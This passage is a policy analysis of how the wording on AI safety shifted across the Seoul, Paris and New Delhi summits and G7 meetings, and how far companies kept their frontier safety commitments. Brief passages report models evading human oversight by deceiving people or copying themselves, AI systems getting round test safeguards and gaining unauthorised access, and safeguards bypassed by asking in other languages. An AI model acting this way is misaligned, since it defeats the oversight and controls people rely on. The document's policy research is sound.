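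### Leaders and ministers at Seoul

At Seoul the governments negotiated two main texts for two groups. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries (the G7, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. The UK government had listed the same ten countries for the closed session on safety testing at Bletchley in 2023, so its guest list became the list of countries in the leaders' group at Seoul.

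The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley declaration but were missing from this one, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

The leaders' text is much closer to the G7's work. In the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders promise to support "the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code and refer to the code's Friends Group and the OECD's principles. They also undertake to protect "democratic values". Australia, South Korea and Singapore therefore backed a code they had not helped to write. None of these passages is in the ministers' statement, which needed the agreement of countries including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda. The difference suggests that the drafters adjusted the text to the audience, but it does not show that any of those countries objected.

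#### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards or should not exist. The leaders' declaration does not mention thresholds, although the smaller group that agreed it might have been expected to go further. The leaders only noted the company commitments, which do mention thresholds.

In the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One is meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and the other is a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The May text thus restored, in more technical language, much of what negotiators had cut from the British draft in October about loss of control, and India, Indonesia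 and Kenya were among its signatories.

The ministers promised only to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which overstates an ambition to develop proposals. The statement agreed at Paris contains no thresholds.

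Some of the ministers' other undertakings applied in practice to very few of their countries. For example, the ministers recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but most of the 27 countries had no company building such models.

#### Inclusion

Both groups called safety, innovation and inclusivity interrelated goals. Innovation and inclusivity were not main themes at Bletchley, and the most likely reason for the change is South Korea, the new co-host. The ministers' encouragement of "low-power AI chips" also suggests South Korean influence, since the country has one of the world's largest chip industries. This is inference, however, because no Korean drafting papers are public.

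The leaders wrote about inclusion in general terms. They wanted to bridge digital divides "between and within countries" and promised to include "a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governance. They did not use the phrase "developing countries", which appears twice in the ministers' text. The ministers saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries, to improve those countries' ability to design AI as well as use it. They also wanted safety testing to take account of different cultures and languages.

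They also encouraged developing countries to participate in "joint efforts and discussions", but tied this mainly to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They offered a part in setting the risk thresholds only to the developing countries already in the talks. As at Bletchley, they offered no money.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On the first day of the Seoul summit the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had made a set of safety promises. Four more had joined by February 2025. The table uses the list of home countries in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* and two compilations, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

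| Home country | First 16 | Joined later | No safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | IBM, Inflection AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | Technology Innovation Institute |
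| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax | Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | Mistral AI | | Mistral AI |

China is the only developing country with a company on the list.

#### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The central promise was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, nine months later. Eight numbered promises cover what the companies should do and report. They would:

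- assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and check how close their models are to them;
- explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, and what they will do if they cannot;
- keep improving their methods, and give staff the responsibility and resources to carry them out;
- report publicly on all this, and explain what part outsiders play.

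The strictest sentence, in the fourth promise, commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. The G7's earlier Hiroshima code contains nothing as definite.

The companies kept a good deal of control, however. Each sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. Companies may also withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

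The main government role goes to a company's "home government", defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies should seek its input on thresholds "as appropriate" and share with it details too sensitive to publish. The 20 signatories have six home governments between them. Britain is not one of them, although it co-hosted the summit and Google's main AI laboratory is in London. The governments of countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, whose citizens use the same models, can read only what the companies publish.

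#### Who negotiated them

Velasco and colleagues, who consulted organisers of earlier summits, write that at Seoul "states secured commitments from companies". The two host governments, the UK and South Korea, are the most likely to have shaped the wording. No drafts are public, nor are the names of the officials and company staff who agreed the wording.

One paragraph of the text lists good practices that the companies would follow, from red-teaming to helping with "the world's greatest challenges". These are the eight voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from American companies in July 2023, in the same order and mostly the same words. The promises on thresholds resemble a newer idea, the frontier safety policy. METR says that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that a company first tried out such a policy that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams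 and Freund from the Oxford-based research group GovAI, identifies that company as Anthropic.

The hosts seem to have asked the industry to adopt what its more cautious members were already doing, which would explain why 16 firms from six countries agreed. It also fits a complaint by Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024), he warned of rules "largely set by industry" and argued that companies have all the leverage in a voluntary system because they can walk away.

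### How far the companies have kept their promises

Many companies at least partly missed the first deadline. A week after the Paris summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not met all components of the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). This is a demanding test, since a company could publish a framework and still fail it.

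In December 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published a framework at all, which is a simpler test. IBM and Samsung are partial cases, since IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. The other five companies that METR did not count were from outside China.

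Some of the published frameworks left out elements that the companies had promised to include. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the core of the Seoul promises into writing.

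Two months later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic weakened its version by dropping its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. Anthropic (2026) said it did so because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk.

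Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but viewed it more positively after studying it closely. They pointed out that the old pause had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also thought it better to drop a promise than to keep one the company would not honour. They still worried that other developers would treat the change as an excuse.

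It is arguable whether Anthropic broke the commitments it made at Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy an unacceptably risky model was the firmest commitment in the text, and Anthropic's policy no longer contains an equivalent. But the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they gave public reasons, which makes the commitment very hard to break, and Anthropic gave its reasons at length. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, makes a similar criticism of voluntary promises in general, including those from Seoul, because companies revise them "unilaterally" under pressure from rivals that can save money by doing less. It rates their institutional design the weakest in its sample.

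Companies' later safety grades give little evidence that signing at Seoul made much difference, though they measure more than compliance with the commitments made there. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave three companies failing grades. Two of these, xAI and Mistral AI, had signed at Seoul, but China's DeepSeek had not.

The promise to publish a framework has had more success as a model for legislation. Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, notes that California, New York and the EU now require some frontier developers to have a framework. Companies covered by those rules must now have one regardless of what they agreed in Seoul.

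Governments and others have continued to collect voluntary pledges, but from a narrower set of firms. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six American companies signed a four-point White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the principles after a meeting with King Charles III.

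## How did the wording change at the Paris and New Delhi summits?

The ministers at Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on risk thresholds to the next summit. In Paris, in February 2025, governments instead adopted a statement about access to AI, jobs, energy and cooperation through the UN, with no thresholds and no mention of frontier AI. A year later, in New Delhi, they endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Most of the substance on frontier risk disappeared under French leadership, but the word "safety" remained in the text until the New Delhi negotiations, where India probably gave it up to get the United States to sign.

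### India as co-chair, and the leaked Paris draft

France convened the Paris summit and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it, but it is unclear what Indian officials contributed to the wording. The first draft was very likely French, because the summit statement cites the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a French initiative on development finance from 2023, and echoes its name in the title. The passages on open models and "digital public goods" (software and data that anyone can use freely) suit India, which promotes its digital payment and identity systems abroad, but they are weak evidence of Indian drafting because France had its own reasons for wanting them.

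*Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced the full 30 January 2025 draft of the Paris statement, whereas only extracts of a Bletchley draft are public. The Paris text changed very little after 30 January. The version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February added a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI.

In the last four days, the negotiators dropped the sentence about mapping existing AI governance. The leaked draft did not contain it, and it appears only in the version that followed comments from EU member states, so it may have been a European request that the French hosts or a government outside the EU then reversed. If anyone asked for language on frontier risk in those four days, the negotiators did not add it.

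### What the Paris statement contains

On access, the governments announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, whose founding members would support work on data, computing power, training and finance. They also stressed the need to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. On sustainability, they welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use, and planned a network of similar observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. On governance, they repeated a promise from the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact to start a global dialogue on AI and an independent scientific panel.

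Developing countries are more visible in the Paris statement than in the Bletchley text. It lists the African Union's AI strategy and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics alongside the G7's Hiroshima process. Three of the four upcoming events it welcomes were in Rwanda, Thailand and China.

The Paris statement has very little on frontier risk. The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or testing before release.

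Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The Paris count reaches six only if it includes the adjective "safe", which appears twice in lists of desirable qualities, and the name of the Bletchley summit.

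Most of the experts Transformer asked about the draft disliked it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on governments testing AI systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "a wasted opportunity". But Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, thought the energy observatory was an important step. Transformer itself complained that the drafters had also neglected present-day harms, since they offered little on energy and work beyond further study.

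### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Singh and colleagues infer from Vice-President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit that the United States objected to regulation. In the speech, Vance called for more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European rules could hold back innovation. The Oman Observer gives the same reason, which is odd because the text regulates nothing. Before the summit, Transformer had predicted that the Trump administration would instead object to the draft's focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Both explanations could be true, and the American government may simply have disliked the text's whole tone.

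Downing Street said it had been unable to agree on all parts of the statement, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Singh and colleagues quote the fuller British explanation that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits that explanation.

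Britain may also have declined to sign the Paris statement because the United States did. Bradley had advised before the summit that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider doing the same. There is no evidence that ministers acted on such advice. But Britain later signed the New Delhi declaration, which has no passage on global governance and does not mention national security. So Britain had either lowered its standards within a year or had reasons beyond its stated objections for rejecting the Paris statement.

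### How governments negotiated the New Delhi declaration

India almost certainly led the drafting of the New Delhi declaration, as hosts usually do. The text opens with a Sanskrit maxim, quotes another, and follows the summit's seven "chakras", or pillars, one by one. The EU's papers do not name the drafters. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) lists a Commission paper of 15 January 2026, written for a meeting of national officials on 22 January, that set out the Commission's plan to join talks on a declaration. A revised draft followed on 10 February, and the Council of the European Union circulated the text for endorsement on 13 February. The process took about four weeks, compared with eleven for Paris.

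The draft of 10 February matches the published declaration apart from small corrections, so negotiation over the wording had finished before the summit opened on 16 February. Neither the speeches in New Delhi nor the final delay affected the wording. On 20 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, postponed publication by a day and told reporters, "We are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He declined to tell them what was in the text, which European officials had already had for ten days.

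#### What Brussels wanted changed

Bertuzzi (2026), in *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, reported that the EU was uneasy about commitments that an early draft of the declaration seemed to imply, and thought India's proposed new bodies would largely duplicate the UN's. He expected the EU to sign the declaration without backing those bodies, so as not to annoy an important trade partner. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, suggests that this is roughly what happened. Some of the cautious wording, such as the repeated "voluntary and non-binding", may therefore be a response to European objections as much as to American ones.

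#### What probably changed for Washington

The EU had no obvious reason to object to the word "safety", which it had endorsed at three summits. India's working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" had also used the word, proposing an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI systems in what Singh and colleagues call the Global South. The declaration instead uses the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and calls the collection the "Trusted AI Commons". According to DGA Group, the collection got its new name during the negotiations, and some provisions appear to have been softened "under external pressure", but DGA Group does not identify the government responsible.

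The United States is the most likely source of the change. It had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute in June 2025. Other omissions from the New Delhi declaration also suggest American influence. The declaration doesn't mention diversity, inclusivity or sustainability, even in adjective form, and Transformer had thought these three themes would deter the Trump administration in Paris. It also omits the word "governance". Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI", as the Oman Observer reported, but his government still endorsed the declaration.

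India had reasons to accommodate the United States. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign of warming relations after a quarrel over Russian oil. The same day the two governments signed a declaration in which they promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". An American signature on the summit text also mattered a good deal to India, since France had failed to get one.

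This evidence is all circumstantial, since none of these accounts quotes an American request, and Indian officials may have removed the difficult words before anyone had to ask. China seems to have had little to do with the change. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by an American think tank, describes a smaller and quieter Chinese delegation than in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during Chinese New Year.

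### The seven pillars

Each pillar has a short passage on why the subject matters, followed by one or two initiatives. The table lists the pillars in the order in which India's Ministry of External Affairs published them.

| Pillar | What governments considered important | Initiative | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Connectivity, and affordable access to AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
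| Economic growth and social good | Copying successful uses of AI, including open-source ones | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry, policies that allow innovation | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | "recognize" |
| Science | Access to research infrastructure | Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | Use of AI to reach knowledge and services | Platform for exchanging practices | "take note" |
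| Human capital | Skills, AI literacy and retraining | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | "take note" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy-efficient systems | Guiding principles | "recognize" |
| | | Infrastructure playbook | "take note" |

"Take note" is as weak here as "note" was at Seoul, so a government could endorse the declaration without taking part in the initiatives, as the EU apparently intended. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI addresses access to computing power and data, which India had made central to the summit, but according to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it.

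The Global AI Impact Commons is the most developed of the initiatives. This public collection of case studies lists each project's results, costs and staffing needs in a standard format, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy the project. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in African countries with similar common-law systems. Singh and colleagues, whose institution helped to build the collection, think it needs permanent funding and should include failed projects.

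The New Delhi text refers to "all countries" and "all sections of society" but never to "developing countries", and it names no sum of money. The omission is strange because the British and French texts use the phrase, while India is itself a developing country. India may have thought that presenting AI as a shared opportunity would attract more signatures than presenting it as something rich countries owed to poor ones.

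### From safety to security

Only the third pillar deals with risks. In it, the governments recognise the value of secure AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical fixes, and policies that allow innovation and serve the public interest. They add that it remains important to better understand "the potential security aspects".

"Security" can mean protecting an AI system from hackers, or protecting people from someone who uses AI to attack them. The drafters did not say which they meant, which probably made the passage easier to sign. The passage also puts industry's voluntary measures before "appropriate policy frameworks". This matches the American preference, although India also favoured light regulation.

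The distance from Bletchley is easiest to see side by side.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Defined, and the main subject | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dangers | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", including from misuse or loss of control | Risks to information integrity | None named |
| Action by governments | Identify risks together and build "risk-based policies" | Start a UN dialogue and panel, study energy use and jobs | Cooperate through voluntary initiatives |
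| Developing countries | Help with capacity and the "development gap" | Help with capacity | Not named |

Critics called the New Delhi text too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). IAPS found that it consisted largely of aspirations drawn from earlier UN resolutions. It also noted that the text fit poorly with speeches at the summit, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI with general human-level abilities could arrive within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought early superintelligence might be "a couple of years away".

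Singh and colleagues are more favourable, arguing that India proved a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win wide agreement to them. The United States, China and Russia all signed, but The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), another consultancy's briefing, attributes the wide support partly to the declaration being non-binding, which made it easy to join. A text with thresholds would have been a much harder test of India's influence. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

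### What companies promised at New Delhi

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, and The Asia Group names 11 of them. Seven are foreign companies that had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, are Indian. The Asia Group's list includes no Chinese companies.

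The companies made two promises. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs and skills. The deadline is the next summit, due in Geneva in June 2027. According to *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026), companies may publish the figures themselves or share them through international collaborations.

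This promise was not very demanding for some of the companies. Anthropic had been publishing figures of this kind since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of how people use ChatGPT that September. Like the hosts at Seoul, India seems to have asked the whole group to adopt a practice that a few members already had.

The second promise is to test how well AI systems work in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests cover poorly. Companies would work together on tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first commitment of its kind and credit it to years of pressure from researchers and campaigners.

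Bhatia and colleagues also explain that translating English tests is not enough. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated American health test may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask. In a better example, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built a set of tests with Indian community health workers, who knew which terms patients use and how long an answer they want. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish their results and let independent researchers run their own tests, because otherwise the promise could become a "box-checking exercise".

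#### How they differ from the Seoul promises

At Seoul, companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and to stop if they could not stay within them. Their two promises at New Delhi would not require them to delay or withhold a model, whatever its tests found. IAPS calls this a retreat, though Fortune still listed the New Delhi promises under the heading "safety commitments".

"Retreat" fairly describes the agenda, but the companies did not withdraw their Seoul promises at New Delhi, and IAPS itself notes that several signatories had never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. A modest promise that companies keep could be worth more than an ambitious one that they ignore. The New Delhi promises also have a date attached, and according to The Asia Group, companies will probably report their progress through the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, part of a reporting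 system that the G7 commissioned.

#### Delivery so far

It is too early to say whether the companies have kept their commitment to publish usage data, because they have until the Geneva summit to do so. There has been some follow-up on languages. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own research body, cited the commitments in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) *and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief shows that the industry is working on multilingual evaluations, but not that any particular company has run them.

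Some companies also announced projects at the summit. Anthropic planned evaluations with three Indian organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, and Cohere's research arm released models that cover more than 70 languages. Governments were slower to open the Trusted AI Commons, which was not yet public when DGA Group wrote its briefing later in February.

### Did India push safety out?

The simplest explanation for the shrinking safety language is that developing countries care more about access and growth, and cut it once they could. The evidence partly supports this. References to safety fell at the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, and vanished at the New Delhi summit, which it hosted. Singh and colleagues, who are sympathetic to India's approach, write that it moved beyond frontier AI and its risks to concentrate on practical uses and the views of the Global South, and that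 India did not push for safety in the declaration. India also chose the seven pillars, and could have devoted one to frontier risk.

It is harder to show that India opposed safety. At Paris, Modi called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI. At New Delhi he asked for responsible frameworks for governing it, according to *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026), which ran under a headline about him and Macron calling for safety. His officials used the word "safety" in the name of the AI Safety Commons they proposed. During the summit, 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, partly to do safety research. India, Indonesia and Kenya had already endorsed a ministerial statement at Seoul about models that deceive their overseers.

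#### The case that others had moved first

The frontier agenda had already lost most of its content by the time India took over. The Paris draft of January 2025 dropped the thresholds, the warnings about misuse and the concern about loss of control. As co-chair, India shares some responsibility, but Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer.

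The United States cannot have been the main cause of the change in wording at Paris. The leaked draft was dated only ten days after President Trump took office, and it already had almost nothing on frontier risk, though it was full of language that his officials disliked. American policy mattered more after Washington refused to sign, because a host that wanted the American signature then had a good idea of what to leave out. Britain, which had begun the summits with a warning about catastrophe, also moved from "safety" towards "security" in the same month as the Paris summit.

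No source shows a company asking for weaker language in either declaration, and the other evidence about industry is mixed. Companies made softer promises at New Delhi than at Seoul, and several had been slow to keep the Seoul ones. But Altman used the New Delhi summit to call for an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much more than any government there agreed to. DGA Group reports that political and industry leaders largely avoided discussing weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control on the main stage, though people discussed them a good deal at side events.

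On balance, the second explanation fits the dates better. France had removed frontier risk from the text before any developing country hosted a summit alone. India could have reversed this but continued in the same direction, probably because it did not want to lose signatures over a subject that was not its priority.

#### Multilingual testing as a safety demand

Both explanations assume that safety shrank, which some people who work on language would dispute. Companies test models for dangerous behaviour mostly in English. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but complies in another language, anyone who speaks that language or has a translation tool can get around the safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the safety of its own members' models in English "may not mirror" their behaviour in other languages. DGA Group likewise reads the New Delhi promise as an extension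 of safety testing.

The argument is a good one, and it undermines the idea that developing countries' concerns compete with worries about catastrophe. Hindi and Swahili speakers benefit from a chatbot that gives sound medical advice in their own language, and everyone benefits from one that will not explain in Swahili how to make a nerve agent. But usefulness and safety need different tests. As Kumar and The Asia Group describe it, the promise covers how well systems perform across languages and cultures, so a company could keep it by checking only whether its model gives useful answers in Hindi.

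## Can the G7 and Europe still set the wording when the United States resists?

India got an American signature at New Delhi with a declaration that left out safety. Later in 2026, some European governments instead wrote firmer texts on frontier AI and went ahead without the United States. Finland and Norway launched one in September, and France launched another in November. The G7's leaders cannot do this because their joint texts need American consent, and they have agreed nothing comparable since the Hiroshima code.

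### The G7 at Kananaskis

The G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, four months after the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement. They adopted a statement, "AI for Prosperity", mostly about helping public services and small businesses use AI and about meeting AI's demand for energy. They did not repeat the Hiroshima code's requests for safety testing and published results. American resistance probably explains only part of this, since the Canadian hosts were also keen to talk about growth.

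G7 members seem to have kept most of their promises. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, puts average compliance with the summit's commitments on AI, quantum computing and digital policy at 91 per cent, and American compliance at 84 per cent. Kirton, who works in the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, takes this as a sign that the G7 can govern AI even with President Trump taking part. But a government that wants its companies to sell more AI would probably help small firms adopt it even without a G7 commitment. The figures are therefore little evidence of how Washington would treat a commitment that slowed its companies down.

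### The G7 at Evian

Expectations for the next summit, at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, were low. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) predicted that the hosts would play down their differences with Washington and that any references to AI governance would be weakened. In the first four days of June, the United States, the European Commission and Canada had each published a separate AI plan. The American plan aimed to keep the country's lead without binding rules, while the other two aimed partly to reduce dependence on American technology.

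#### Access for "trusted partners"

On Friday 12 June, three days before the summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Digital Watch. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

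The other G7 governments had good reason to worry. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and organisations in more than 15 countries had been using it to check their own systems. The EU was seeking access to study the model. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that at Evian, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that American officials now saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but described the cut-off as "strictly nationalist".

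On the sidelines of the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed a way round the restrictions, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Under the plan, the United States would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. The details come from three unnamed diplomats in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, and that talks were continuing.

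The plan matters for the wording of safety texts because it gave Washington something to bargain with. A government that is asking Lutnick for access to Mythos is badly placed to insist on a paragraph that his colleagues dislike. This is an inference from the governments' positions, as none of the diplomats said the United States linked access to the wording. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, says mid-sized economies risk having the best capabilities withheld if they adopt foreign frontier models, and may fall permanently behind if they hold back. Its third option is for these countries to pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own models. That would take years, and the governments at Evian wanted access immediately.

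#### The lunch with AI executives

On the last day the leaders had a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and some start-ups. In the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call the invitation unprecedented. Kirton points out that G7 leaders held a similar session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under French chairmanship, but says this lunch was only for AI companies.

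Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to propose a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, two people who knew about the discussion told CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI instead asked for an international forum on testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

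Amodei was asking Washington to lead five days after it had forced his company's best models offline. One reason may be that a coalition with agreed standards could have given the American government grounds to let allies back in. Kirton adds that companies might also want common rules because they would rather not follow eight sets of regulations, and because they could tell Trump that American networks would be safer with help from allies. For the Europeans, though, an American-led coalition would reverse the position of 2023, when von der Leyen could describe the G7's code as reflecting EU values. They would probably have a seat, but Washington would have the main say over the standards.

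#### The leaders' texts

G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Evian. The one that deals most directly with AI is about children. It covers safety by design, chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

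The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of these texts, although the OECD had relaunched its reporting framework less than three weeks earlier. It seems more likely that the United States did not want it mentioned than that the leaders thought the subject too technical. France, which chaired the Evian summit, is unlikely to have wanted it left out in June, because when it drafted a text in November for a group without the United States, it put the Hiroshima process first among the existing efforts. The Hiroshima framework reappeared in October, but only in a statement by the French chair. Chairs often issue their own statements when members cannot agree on a joint one, though that may not have been the reason here.

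#### What the invited partners could influence

France also invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt and, according to Tanner and colleagues, involved them throughout the discussions. The five could therefore raise their concerns and lobby other leaders in person. But they could not block a G7 declaration, which only members adopt, and they had no say over who would get access to American models. Nothing in the public accounts of the trusted-partner talks suggests that any of them was a candidate.

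The five countries probably had their best chance of influence on child safety, where their interests differed least from those of the G7. It was also the only subject for which the G7's digital ministers invited them in October.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, at the start of the week when leaders gather at the UN in New York. The appeal is about 240 words long and much blunter than the summit declarations. After a few lines on AI's promise and risks, the leaders say that AI systems have recently got round the safeguards of their tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission, whereas governments at Bletchley had written mostly about what frontier models might do in the future.

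#### The three demands

The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains one demand for each of three groups:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
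3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders address the first demand to companies, but a company can make testing mandatory only for itself. They may have meant that companies should bind themselves, or that governments should pass laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, took it as a call for mandatory testing, as most readers probably did.

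The third demand goes furthest. No summit declaration since 2023 had proposed an international institution with powers of this kind, and governments' joint texts had not included capability thresholds since Seoul. However, "explore" is a cautious verb, and the leaders did not say what states would do after meeting.

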